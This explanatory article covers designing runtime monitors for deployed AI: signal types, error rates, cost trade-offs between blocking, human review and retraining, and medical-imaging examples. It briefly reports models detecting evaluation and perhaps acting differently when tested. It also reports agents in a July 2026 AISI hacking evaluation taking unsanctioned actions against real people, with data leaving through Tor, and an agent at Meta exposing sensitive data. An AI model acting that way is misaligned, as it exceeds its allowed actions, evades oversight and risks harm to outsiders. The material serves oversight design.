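# Designing Runtime Monitors That Alert People or Guide Retraining in Deployed AI Systems

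## What runtime monitors do and the three ways to respond to them

A runtime monitor is software that observes an AI system, called the monitored model, while it is in use and computes signals from what it observes. A signal is a number or label that describes one case or a period of time, such as a score for how unusual an X-ray looks or the share of loan applications that a model rejected last week. A signal that crosses a threshold and goes to a person is called an alert.

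Engineers monitor an ordinary web service by tracking response times, error counts and hours of downtime. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, explain that these measures are not enough for a system that has learned its behaviour from data, because it can stay online and return well-formed answers on time, without any error message, while the answers get worse. Monitoring an AI system therefore means measuring the quality of its answers as well as the health of its servers.

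### What a monitor can observe

A monitor can draw on a system's inputs, internal states, outputs and actions. *TERMon* (2026), a design for a hardware monitor that runs beside a small neural network, uses eight numbers to cover all of these except actions. Two are the mean and spread of the input values. Three describe activations, the numbers that units inside the network pass on. These are the average activation in an early layer, the fraction of activations in that layer that equal zero, and the largest activation in a later layer. The last three describe the output: the probability the network assigns to its top answer, the gap in probability between its top two answers, and the entropy, which measures how evenly the network spreads probability over all possible answers. A device can compute all eight without knowing the correct answer, which is rarely available during operation.

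Actions matter most for AI agents. These are systems, usually language models, that carry out a task in many steps, for example by editing files or running commands. An agent's transcript records its instructions, what it wrote (including its reasoning, where the company keeps that), and what it did. The final answer alone can mislead because, as Naveed and colleagues note, an agent may have repeated steps in a loop, called tools it did not need, or reached a correct answer through an unsafe action. Companies can also monitor the hardware and users' interactions with the system, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment of general-purpose AI.

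A monitor can use only the data its operator can access. A company that trained its own model can read the activations, but a hospital that bought one usually cannot. According to *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025), every radiology model in clinical use that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared is a black box, so a buyer has only the input and the output. Monitors are also limited by coverage, the share of the system's activity that the monitor receives. If half of a company's agents send no transcripts to the monitor, it cannot flag anything those agents do.

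### How monitoring differs from testing before release

A runtime monitor works with whatever inputs users send, and the right answers arrive late or never. This makes monitoring harder than testing, where testers choose their cases in advance and normally know the right answers. Companies monitor anyway because tests miss some problems.

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) give several reasons for this in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-4. Most tests take place in controlled settings that leave out the variety of real use. A model can also respond differently to the same input, so passing a test once does not guarantee passing it again. Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in tests than in deployment.

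OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which the company made available for limited internal use under monitoring. During that use, OpenAI observed unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had not captured. It paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures found through monitoring, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access with monitoring still in place.

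### Three responses and their timescales

Automatic mitigation is a block, correction, fallback or shutdown that a signal triggers without a human decision. A common form is a filter that removes a forbidden passage from a chatbot's reply. The filter has to finish before the reply reaches the user, so it has milliseconds to a few seconds to run. Working this fast takes computing power. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, report that Anthropic's real-time filters at first added 23% to the computation. The company later cut that to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and reserving the heavier analysis for the small share that looked risky.

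In human review, a person examines an alert and decides what to do. This can take minutes if the reviewer already has the case open, as a radiologist reading a scan does, but it takes hours or days if the alert waits in a queue. Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, asked 91 practitioners how long they needed to identify and fix a problem in a running system. Sixteen per cent said less than a day, 44% one to two days, 23% three to five days, 4% exactly a week and 12% more than a week. These times run from detection to repair and include problems such as slow servers and crashes, so they are only a rough guide to how long it takes to review one alert.

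Periodic retraining means updating the monitored model every few days to months, using data collected through monitoring. Each update requires gathering enough cases, establishing the correct answers, and training and testing the new version. Retraining benefits only later cases, so it does not help, for example, a patient whose scan the old version misread.

These timescales matter because harm has a timescale too. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, makes the point that detecting an anomaly achieves nothing if the response comes after safe intervention has become impossible. The framework therefore asks designers to write down five things for every condition they monitor:

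- the assumption or constraint at stake
- the signal, and how often it updates
- the threshold or decision rule
- the required response and its deadline
- the authority who confirms or resolves the event

The deadline is easy to leave out. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal agent at Meta that, in March 2026, exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. A review process that takes one to two days, the most common answer in the practitioner survey, would have been far too slow for that leak but adequate for a model whose accuracy falls by a point over a year.

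A single monitor can also combine responses. The monitor OpenAI built after its incident can pause an agent's session (automatic mitigation) and alert the user, who examines the session and may let the agent continue.

Other monitors leave every decision to people. Fang and colleagues built a monitor from five extra models that read the same head scans as a commercial detector of bleeding in the brain. When the extra models disagree with the detector, the radiologist knows to rely less on the detector. A company that runs many AI coding agents has a similar task, but with transcripts instead of scans. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes how AI developers monitor their internal agents. Separate AI models read the transcripts and flag suspicious activity, and human reviewers judge what the models flagged. This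 is called offline monitoring because it examines actions after the agents have carried them out.

### Anomaly, conflict and drift

An anomaly is a case or pattern that departs from a stated reference for normal behaviour. If a hospital's detector was trained almost entirely on scans of adults, a scan of a two-month-old baby is an anomaly. The detector may still read that scan correctly, so an anomaly is worth checking but doesn't prove there was an error.

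A conflict is a disagreement between two sources that should agree. The brain-bleed monitor checks for conflicts, such as when the detector reports no bleeding but four of the five extra models report some. An output can also conflict with a rule, or an agent's action with the user's instruction.

Drift is a change over time that shows only across many cases. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data drift, in which the inputs move away from the training data, from concept drift, in which the relation between inputs and correct outputs changes. For example, a model that learned to estimate house prices from large houses faces data drift if a builder fills the town with small flats. It faces concept drift if interest rates rise and the same house now sells for less, even though the inputs look the same as before.

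Four rates describe how well a monitor separates bad cases from good ones. The counts below come from the 2,919 scans Fang and colleagues used to test their monitor with the FDA-cleared detector. A bad case here is a scan the detector got wrong, and any disagreement from the five extra models counts as a flag.

| | Detector wrong | Detector right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags the scan | 454 | 848 | 1,302 |
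| Monitor does not flag it | 138 | 1,479 | 1,617 |
| Total | 592 | 2,327 | 2,919 |

The base rate, the share of all cases that are truly bad, is 592 of 2,919, or 20%. Recall, the share of truly bad cases that the monitor flags, is 454 of 592, or 77%. Precision, the share of alerts that are truly bad cases, is 454 of 1,302, or 35%. The false positive rate, the share of good cases that the monitor flags, is 848 of 2,327, or 36%. In practice Fang and colleagues use a stricter rule that flags fewer scans, so these percentages illustrate the definitions rather than the performance a radiologist would see.

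Precision depends heavily on the base rate of errors. Suppose the detector erred on only 1 scan in 100, and the monitor's recall and false positive rate stayed the same. Out of 10,000 scans, the monitor would flag 77 of the 100 errors, along with about 3,600 scans the detector had read correctly. Precision would fall from 35% to about 2%, so a reviewer would have to open about fifty alerts to find one real error.

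### How established the practice is

Of the 91 practitioners surveyed by Naveed and colleagues in 2025, 77% said they monitor their deployed systems. Of all respondents, 47% used automated techniques, 19% monitored by hand, 9% relied on user feedback and 2% mixed these methods. The sample was small and far from random. Participants were recruited through social media, direct messages on LinkedIn and a paid panel, and 35% lived in Pakistan. An earlier survey of 188 practitioners by Zimelewicz and colleagues, cited by Naveed and colleagues, found that most deployed models had no monitoring. The two results may be compatible, since a practitioner who monitors one system out of several can truthfully answer yes, but neither gives a reliable figure for the industry.

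The November 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues covers 94 sources on the monitoring that people build and use. Of these, 37 are academic and 57 are "gray" literature, such as preprints and the websites of monitoring tools. The review excludes methods tested only on benchmarks, so it describes practice better than it describes research. It divides monitoring into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond. Software does most of the detecting and alerting, while people still do much of the work of choosing what to measure and finding out what an alert means. Only two of the 94 sources describe monitoring for concept drift, perhaps because measuring it directly requires correct answers, which live systems often lack.

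There is little evidence that the monitors work. Of the 78 sources that present an approach or a tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and 9 evaluate monitoring in live production. Nearly all of the 45 are gray literature, mainly tool vendors' own pages. A vendor's customer count doesn't measure how many bad cases its product catches.

Tools for monitoring AI agents are even less mature. Srikumar and Nguyen argue in an opinion piece that no mature infrastructure yet exists for monitoring agents at the scale companies deploy them. They point out that storing every step an agent takes is costly, and that several companies often hold the records and do not share them.

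NIST AI 800-4 is an attempt to give the field a common vocabulary. Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops in April and May 2025 and on 87 papers, and they sort monitoring into six categories:

- functionality: whether the system continues to work as intended
- operational: whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure
- human factors: whether the system is transparent to people and its outputs are of high quality
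- security: whether it withstands attacks and misuse
- compliance: whether it follows laws and other rules
- large-scale impacts: whether it promotes human flourishing

The brain-bleed monitor belongs under functionality. Monitoring coding agents for sabotage falls mostly under security, a category that also includes deceptive behaviour by the AI system itself.

The document lists problems but sets no standard. It leaves open how often to monitor, whether to do so on a schedule or in response to particular events, and how to balance automated monitoring with monitoring that people validate. On frequency, one workshop participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Another participant found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

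## Choosing between automatic action, human review and retraining

The designer of a monitor has to decide what its signal should trigger. A high suspicion score from a monitor that reads agents' transcripts could pause the agent, open a case for a reviewer, or go into a log that engineers use before the next training run. The choice depends on how quickly harm would follow, whether it is reversible, how precise the signal is, how much harm a wrong block would do, how quickly a reviewer can act, and whether the fault is isolated or part of a pattern.

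### What the choice depends on

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises placing human checkpoints where intervention can still change the outcome, because harm can occur before a reviewer has time to act. If a company can't reverse a code change after deploying it, someone who reviews the change afterward can only document the result.

Whether a system can recover from a failure depends on the remedies available. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested this with simulated robot arms. They saved the state of the simulation at regular points in each run, then restarted it many times from each point to see which responses would still complete the task. One robot controller failed on 66 of 481 tasks. If the controller carried on unaided, only 14 of the 66 failed runs had a saved point from which its estimated chance of success was at least 50%. That number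 rose to 34 when the researchers added a scripted manoeuvre in which the arm freezes, sometimes releases its grip, and pulls back. With other controllers and tasks, the same script made recovery less likely, so designers need to test a planned remedy before relying on it.

An agent that errs or exceeds its instructions can do more harm when it has more access and the stakes are higher, according to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

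A stricter threshold usually gives fewer false alarms but more misses, so designers can partly choose a monitor's precision. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a monitor for coding agents that measures how much an agent moves in cycles. At a strict threshold, every alarm in the test flagged a real failure, but the monitor caught only 11.3% of failures. At a looser threshold, it caught 85.2% of failures, and 86.4% of its alarms were correct. The paper recommends the strict threshold for automatic intervention, such as resetting the agent, and the looser one for alerting a person. A company could use both at once, resetting the agent only in the clearest cases. However, the figures come from one agent's runs, and the monitor triggered too often on some other sets of tasks.

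What the precision figure measures also matters. *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) describes a monitor for a Renault system that inspects photographs of welds. The monitor caught 90% to 100% of badly blurred or badly lit images, depending on the defect, and 68% to 79% of its alarms were correct. An alarm counted as correct if the photograph was poor, even if the system had judged the weld correctly, so the chance that a flagged weld was misjudged could be much lower than the precision figure.

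The same paper reports from industrial experience that one wrong prediction rarely leads directly to a hazard, because engineers have designed out single points of failure. The danger grows when a model keeps failing, since another fault may then occur at the same time. This reasoning doesn't cover an agent that can delete a database in one step with no backup. Where it does apply, a run of similar errors, unlike a single error, calls for a change to the model or to how people use it. If a brain-bleed detector misreads images from a new scanner, radiologists can correct each reading, but the errors will continue until someone retrains the detector or stops using it on that scanner.

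### Comparing the expected costs

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed choosing between a person and a machine by expected value. Their method takes the probabilities of misses and false alarms for each, the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and the prior probability of a failure. A simpler version compares three responses to a case that a monitor has already flagged. It needs five quantities:

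- p, the chance that the flagged case is truly bad, which is the precision of the signal
- H, the harm a bad case does if nobody intervenes
- B, the cost of blocking a good case
- R, the cost of one review
- a, the share of the harm that a reviewer can still prevent

An automatic block has an expected loss of (1 − p)B, because it does damage only when the case was good. Review afterwards has an expected loss of R + p(1 − a)H, because the organisation pays for every review and, when the case is bad, also suffers the harm that came too early for the reviewer to prevent. Logging the case for retraining has an expected loss of pH, because it prevents none of the harm from that case. The calculation assumes that a block stops all the harm and that storage costs nothing.

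Suppose a bad case does £10,000 of harm, a wrong block costs £300 and a review costs £20. Only the ratios between these amounts affect the choice. If 2% of flagged cases are bad and a reviewer can prevent 90% of the harm, the average cost per flagged case is 0.98 × £300 = £294 for blocking, £20 + 0.02 × 0.1 × £10,000 = £40 for review, and 0.02 × £10,000 = £200 for logging. The table adds two variations.

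| Chance the case is bad (p) | Share of harm preventable (a) | Block | Review afterwards | Log for retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.9 | 294 | **40** | 200 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 294 | 220 | **200** |
| 0.1 | 0 | **270** | 1,020 | 1,000 |

Review is by far the cheapest response in the first row. In the second row, the reviewer comes too late to prevent any harm, so the organisation pays 20 for a review and still suffers the full harm. Blocking is still too expensive there, because 98 of every 100 blocks would stop good cases. In the third row, one in ten flagged cases is bad, which makes blocking the cheapest response.

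The formulas also give the precision at which the best choice changes. Review is better than logging when p is above R/(aH), which is 0.2% with the costs in the first row. Blocking is better than review when p is above (B − R)/(B + (1 − a)H), which is 21.5%. Review is the best choice between those two values, and this wide range helps explain why fairly imprecise monitors can still be useful to people. When a is zero, review is never the best choice, and the switch from logging to blocking comes at B/(B + H), or 2.9%.

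The brain-bleed monitor is close to the opposite extreme. The radiologist is already reading the scan, so checking a disagreement takes little extra work, and the check happens before the report goes out. If a reviewer could prevent all the harm, blocking would be better than review only when p exceeded 1 − R/B, or 93% with the figures above. A hospital's own figures will differ, but review is usually the better choice when it takes little work and happens in time to prevent harm.

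### What the calculation leaves out

The formula for review assumes that the reviewer always recognises a bad case. If reviewers recognise only 70% of them, the cost in the first row rises from 40 to 94, which is still the lowest of the three. But reviewers can do worse than this, and they may disagree about what counts as bad.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, examined both problems with 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. Three simulated reviewers, all language models with different instructions, agreed only moderately on which actions were risky (Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). Turan then simulated a human reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 reviews and gets steadily worse after that. When the system sent 64% of actions to this reviewer, 42% of the dangerous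 ones got through. When it sent all of them, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. Turan assumed the pattern of fatigue and did not measure it in people, so these percentages don't predict how often real reviewers would miss dangerous actions. But if every alert makes the next review worse, R and a can't stay fixed, so thresholds have to fit the reviewers' time.

The calculation also leaves out the value of learning from reviews. A review produces a confirmed answer that engineers can use to retrain the model or improve the monitor. In the second row of the table, review costs 20 more than logging, so it would be the better choice if a confirmed answer were worth more than 20. Automatic blocking can prevent engineers from getting this information, because a blocked action never runs and nobody finds out whether it would have done harm. An organisation that blocks automatically should therefore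 have people examine a sample of what it blocked.

The calculation also covers only flagged cases, so it ignores the bad cases the monitor missed. H is an average, so an H of 10,000 could mean that every bad case costs 10,000, or that one in a thousand costs 10 million and the rest cost nothing. A company that could not survive the larger loss has reason to block at a lower precision than the formula gives. Legal duties may also rule out the cheapest option.

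### Holding an action until a person decides

A designer can make an action wait for a decision instead of blocking it automatically or reviewing it afterwards. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), the software suspends the agent, sends the decision to a higher authority, and resumes the agent only when the answer arrives. That authority can be a person, another agent or an automated workflow, but the design counts as human review only if a person decides.

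Holding an action lets a reviewer stop it before it does irreversible harm, but it also delays good actions. If D is the cost of making a good action wait, holding costs R + (1 − p)D, assuming again that the reviewer judges correctly. In the second row of the table, holding beats logging as long as D is below about 184. In the third row, it beats blocking as long as D is below about 278. In the first row, where review afterwards costs only 40, holding is worthwhile only if D is below about 20. So it makes sense to hold a deployment or a message to a customer, but to let the agent carry on with an edit that a reviewer can reverse the next day.

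Good engineering can reduce D. *Right to History* (2026) proposes a system in which only the held action waits, and the agent may continue with other work. The operator can also set a time limit, after which the system rejects the action if nobody has reviewed it. This prevents a dangerous action from going through because a reviewer is absent, but it also blocks every good action that nobody reviews in time.

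The other way to save time is to hold fewer actions for review. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first rejects actions on a forbidden list, then allows those on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person. Designers sort the actions by how reversible they are and how much damage a mistake would do. The paper cites as an example Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, whose five permission levels range from asking about everything dangerous to asking about nothing.

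Users who get too many approval requests tend to let the agent run everything without asking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents mishandling users' files and found that problems with the user's own review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the agent had this blanket permission, which some people grant to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Because the researchers started from reports of trouble, these numbers don't measure how often approval prompts prevent damage. They do suggest that the delay from approval prompts leads some people to switch them off.

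An organisation can measure much of this. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal, and testing whether reviewers catch errors deliberately planted in proposals. If approval is a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than the company's policy states. For agents that hand over to a person only when something goes wrong, the paper also recommends measuring how long the person takes to acknowledge the alert, how long they take to gain competent control, and what the agent does in the meantime. With these measurements, a designer could estimate *a* much more accurately than by guessing.

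### The case for and against automatic circuit breakers

A circuit breaker automatically slows a whole service, switches it to a backup or shuts it down when a measurement crosses a limit. One example in the Alan Turing Institute's *Runtime Monitoring and Circuit Breakers* is a medical system that stops recommending diagnoses if its confidence falls below 85%, its error rate exceeds 2% or its responses become too slow.

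The main argument for a breaker is that it can act at any hour, before a fault in one component spreads to others, and no reviewer can match that speed. But it works only for faults that show up quickly in the measurements. The Alan Turing Institute notes that gradual decline and sophisticated attacks can stay within the limits while the damage accumulates, and that the monitoring software can itself become a source of instability. In the medical example, the hospital also can't calculate an error rate until it knows the correct diagnoses, which may take days. A breaker that relies on confidence and response time would miss some of the errors that matter most, because a model can be confident and wrong.

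The main argument against breakers is the cost of false alarms. By the formulas above, a breaker saves money only if its false positive rate is below the ratio of bad cases to good ones multiplied by recall and by H/B. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues derived a limit of the same form for robots that stop and start again after an alarm. Even an ideal detector that recognised every failure immediately could interrupt only 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs before the losses from wasted restarts exceeded those from never intervening. The real monitors passed 61 of 75 checks based on the usual measures of accuracy and timing, but the researchers did not establish in any of 15 comparisons that acting on the alarms led to smaller losses than ignoring them.

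That result is strong evidence against choosing a breaker by its detection scores, but weaker evidence against breakers in general, because a failed run in the experiment wasted little more than the time it took to reach its 220-step limit. Far more wrong blocks are acceptable in the worked example, where harm is 33 times as bad as a wrong block. Even if only one case in a hundred were bad, a breaker that caught every bad case could wrongly block about a third of the good ones and still do no worse than having no breaker. Breakers therefore suit rare, severe harm better than frequent, minor failures.

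Designers can also reduce the disruption a false alarm causes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that stopping all execution can let one ambiguous case block unrelated low-risk work. Pausing one agent or withdrawing one permission avoids most of that disruption. Similarly, a shopping site can switch from a complex recommendation model to a simple one, and its customers may hardly notice. Designers can then keep stopping the whole service as a last resort for faults that have already spread.

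### The July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute

An incident at AISI shows these considerations in practice. In July 2026, the institute tested several models' hacking skills with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the 122 runs took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July.

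On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the relevant machines.

The human response was fast, but the alert came about three days after the first unsanctioned actions. Faster reviewers could have saved an hour at most. By the time the alert arrived, a reviewer could prevent only a small share of the harm from the earlier actions, because that share depends on how long ago the action happened. The detection was also partly luck, since the same actions without Tor would not have set off that particular alert.

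It is better to stop such actions before they take effect, because wrongly interrupting a test run means little more than running it again, while nobody can reliably recall a message that has reached a stranger. If the potential harm were 100 times that of an interrupted run, automatic blocking would do less expected harm than doing nothing, even at a precision of 1%. AISI found no real-world harm from these actions, but described the margin as narrow in several cases. It also wrote that monitoring built to watch the evaluation as it ran "could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner".

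Such a monitor's precision is uncertain. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack computers, so the monitor has to distinguish permitted targets from forbidden ones. One way to cope with that uncertainty could be to hold an agent's first contact with any unapproved outside address. Limiting which addresses agents can reach is simpler, since it needs no judgement about each action. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations, then introduced tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring. The institute was ready to resume most of its evaluation work around 1 October.

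## Signals that a single prediction may be wrong

The correct answer usually arrives too late to help with the current case, so a monitor has to estimate from other evidence whether a prediction is wrong. Five kinds of signal are common, and they differ in what access to the model they need.

| Signal | What raises suspicion | Detects | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | The model gives its answer a low probability | Anomaly | Output probabilities |
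| Distance | The case is unlike the training data | Anomaly | Training data, and usually the activations |
| Conformal set | Several answers, or none, pass a calibrated cut-off | Anomaly | Output probabilities and labelled cases |
| Written rule | The output breaks a rule or contradicts another source | Conflict | Inputs and outputs |
| Disagreement | Other models give a different answer | Conflict | Inputs and outputs, plus labelled data to train the other models |

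A hospital that buys the brain-bleed detector Fang and colleagues monitored doesn't get its probabilities or training data, so it can use only written rules and disagreement to flag predictions that may be wrong.

### The model's own confidence

Most classifiers compute a probability for each possible answer, and the highest of these is the model's confidence. The monitor sends a case to a person when confidence falls below a threshold. Low confidence counts as an anomaly because it is compared with the model's normal confidence. This signal takes almost no computation, and in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) cite comparisons in which more complex methods did not consistently beat it.

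A classifier's confidence can mislead because its probabilities must add up to 100% across the classes it was trained on. A classifier trained on cats and dogs has to divide the probability between "cat" and "dog" even when the picture shows an airplane. It can give nearly all of the probability to one of them if the airplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, measured how often this happens with 14 image classifiers. A confidence threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

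The opposite mistake, low confidence on an ordinary image, is also common. A photograph of two objects can have two correct labels, so the model divides its probability between them. A confidence monitor would send that photograph to a reviewer but would not flag the airplane.

### Distance from the training data

A monitor can instead measure how far a case lies from the examples the model learned from. The Mahalanobis distance does this by comparing features, the activations just before the network computes its probabilities. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, describe the standard method:

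1. Run the training cases through the network and average the features of each class c. Call this average μ_c.
2. Compute the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary around their class averages and how they vary together. All classes share one matrix.
3. For a new case x with features φ(x), compute its distance from each class: d_c(x) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c).
4. Take the smallest of these distances, and raise an alert if it exceeds a threshold. Researchers usually set the threshold so that 95% of familiar cases pass.

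The term Σ⁻¹ scales each difference by how much the features normally vary. For example, if two unrelated features have variances of 4 and 1, a case that differs from the class average by 4 on only the first feature has a distance of 4²/4 = 4. The same difference on only the second gives 4²/1 = 16, because a difference that large is rarer for that feature.

The method assumes that the features of each class follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and that every class has the same spread. Müller and Hein found that some networks violate these assumptions badly. On one benchmark, the 95% threshold let through 31.3% of unfamiliar images with one network and 58.2% with another that was slightly better at classifying. Much of the problem was that the lengths of the feature vectors varied far more than the assumptions allow. Rescaling every vector to the same length before the first step improved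 detection consistently across 44 models.

Rescaling features can't help when they lack the information needed to tell unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The network had not been trained to tell dogs from cats, so the features of the two animals overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.537 at separating dogs from the familiar images, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

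A model is not always wrong on unfamiliar inputs, as Lin and Dutta (2025) point out about self-driving race cars in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) shows how weak the link between unfamiliarity and error can be. The paper's model locates runways in images taken during landing, and it was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. One monitor used no information from the model and flagged images whose brightness, colour saturation, complexity or amount of edges was extreme compared with the training images. The model was wrong on about 21% of the flagged images, so the monitor did barely better than picking images at random.

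Another of their monitors learned the range of feature values that the network produces when its predictions are correct, and flagged anything outside that range. About 38% of its alerts were for real errors. This suggests using correct predictions to define the normal range, where engineers have the access to do so. But the monitor still caught only a fifth of the network's errors, because a network can be wrong about an image even when its feature values are within the normal range.

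### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, give the procedure for a yes/no medical classifier:

1. Collect n cases with known answers that the model did not train on.
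2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct answer.
3. Choose a tolerated error rate α. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the cut-off q.
4. For a new case, put every answer with a probability of at least 1 − q into the set.

With 99 calibration cases and α = 10%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.7, so an answer needs a probability of at least 30% to enter the set. If the model gives a scan an 80% probability of bleeding, the set contains only "bleeding". If it gives 60%, the set contains both answers, and the monitor sends the scan to a person. If the cut-off is below 0.5, a scan with a probability near 50% produces an empty set, which should also go to a person.

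Conformal prediction guarantees that P(correct answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α if the calibration cases and the new cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability (*Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing*, 2024). In practice, the new patients have to resemble the calibration patients in both their scans and how often they have the disease. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines the guarantee as an average over the whole distribution of calibration data and new cases, so it does not guarantee this probability for a particular patient.

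Prediction sets, which list the answers a model considers plausible, can become unreliable when the model is used at a different hospital. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models that predict kidney disease, with sets meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time. On patients from another source, they did so only 22% to 25% of the time. Two of the models still gave a single answer for almost every patient, so about three quarters of those patients got a wrong answer with no sign of doubt. Mehrtens and colleagues found that sets for tissue images from new clinics also contained the right answer less often than intended, and fixed this by recalibrating on 1,000 labelled images from those clinics.

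A guarantee that holds on average can still allow dangerous errors. Li, Liu and colleagues studied a model that predicted which of 123 lung cancer patients would die within two years; 28 did. Under their rule, a patient skipped human review only if the prediction set contained survival alone. After they adjusted the model for the death rate in this group, the sets contained the right answer 91% of the time, and the share of patients needing review fell from 100% to 42.5%. But on average, 39% of the patients who died had skipped review.

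The guarantee allows this because nearly all the errors can fall on the smaller group. With a death rate of 22.8% and α = 10%, it only ensures that the sets are right for 1 − 0.10/0.228 = 56% of those who die. Calibrating separately for deaths and survivals reduced the wrongly released share to 1.7%, but sent 95.6% of patients to review. At α = 10%, separate calibration needs at least nine deaths to set a cut-off for deaths, but the calibration groups of 31 patients contained about seven on average.

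A conformal set is still useful for choosing which cases a person should see, but it is computed from the same probabilities as the confidence signal. If the model gives a real bleed a 1% probability, the set will normally contain only "no bleeding".

### Written rules

A written rule can catch some of these confident errors because it ignores the model's probabilities. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) describes such rules as short programs that read a model's inputs and outputs and return a score for how serious the problem appears to be. In one example, a model checks for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. European guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal before a diagnosis, so a model whose answer switches back and forth within a few seconds must be wrong at some point.

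Another rule, for a self-driving car, checks whether the camera's model detects something wherever the laser sensor's model detects an object. A mismatch proves that at least one model is wrong, but not which one. As written, the rule doesn't flag objects that only the camera's model detects, and no comparison of the two models can reveal a pedestrian that both miss.

Across four applications, 88% to 100% of the cases that Kang and colleagues' rules flagged were real errors, including some of the model's most confident predictions. Each rule took at most 60 lines of code. But even a very precise rule finds only the kinds of mistakes that somebody anticipated.

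Rules can also describe the conditions a model was built for. Dario and colleagues, for example, checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the limits set for their runway model. Such a check needs little computation and is easy to explain, but the model was wrong on only about 22% of the flagged images, again close to its overall error rate.

Combining signals catches more errors but adds false alarms. When Dario and colleagues used the position rule, the image check and the feature check together, they caught 48% of the errors but also wrongly rejected 31% of all images. In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues recommend placing a monitor only where engineers have identified a specific threat to an input, an intermediate result or an output. In their example, a system diagnoses heart disease from heart traces, ultrasound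 images and patient records, and a monitor on the images would not detect a wrong age in the record.

### Disagreement among models: the brain-bleed study

Disagreement among several models can signal a wrong prediction if the models make different mistakes. A common approach is to train the same network several times from different random starting points. Li, Lu and colleagues argue that this becomes less useful for spotting unfamiliar inputs as the training data grows, because the models converge on the same answers, including the same wrong ones.

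Fang and colleagues aimed for more variety by training five networks with different architectures on 18,370 public head scans, 41% of which showed bleeding. They ran the five networks alongside the commercial detector on 2,919 scans from their own institution, using radiologists' readings as the correct answers. It is uncertain how independent the five were of the detector, since the vendor may have trained it on the same public scans.

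The detector rarely raised a false alarm but missed many bleeds. By the study's counts, it correctly cleared 1,544 of 1,604 scans without bleeding (96%) and found 783 of 1,315 bleeds (60%). Its reports of bleeding were right 93% of the time overall and 97% of the time when all five models agreed. Its negative reports were right 74% of the time overall and 88% of the time when all five agreed. Agreement therefore helped indicate which reports were right, though 45% of these scans showed bleeding, far more than in most hospital departments.

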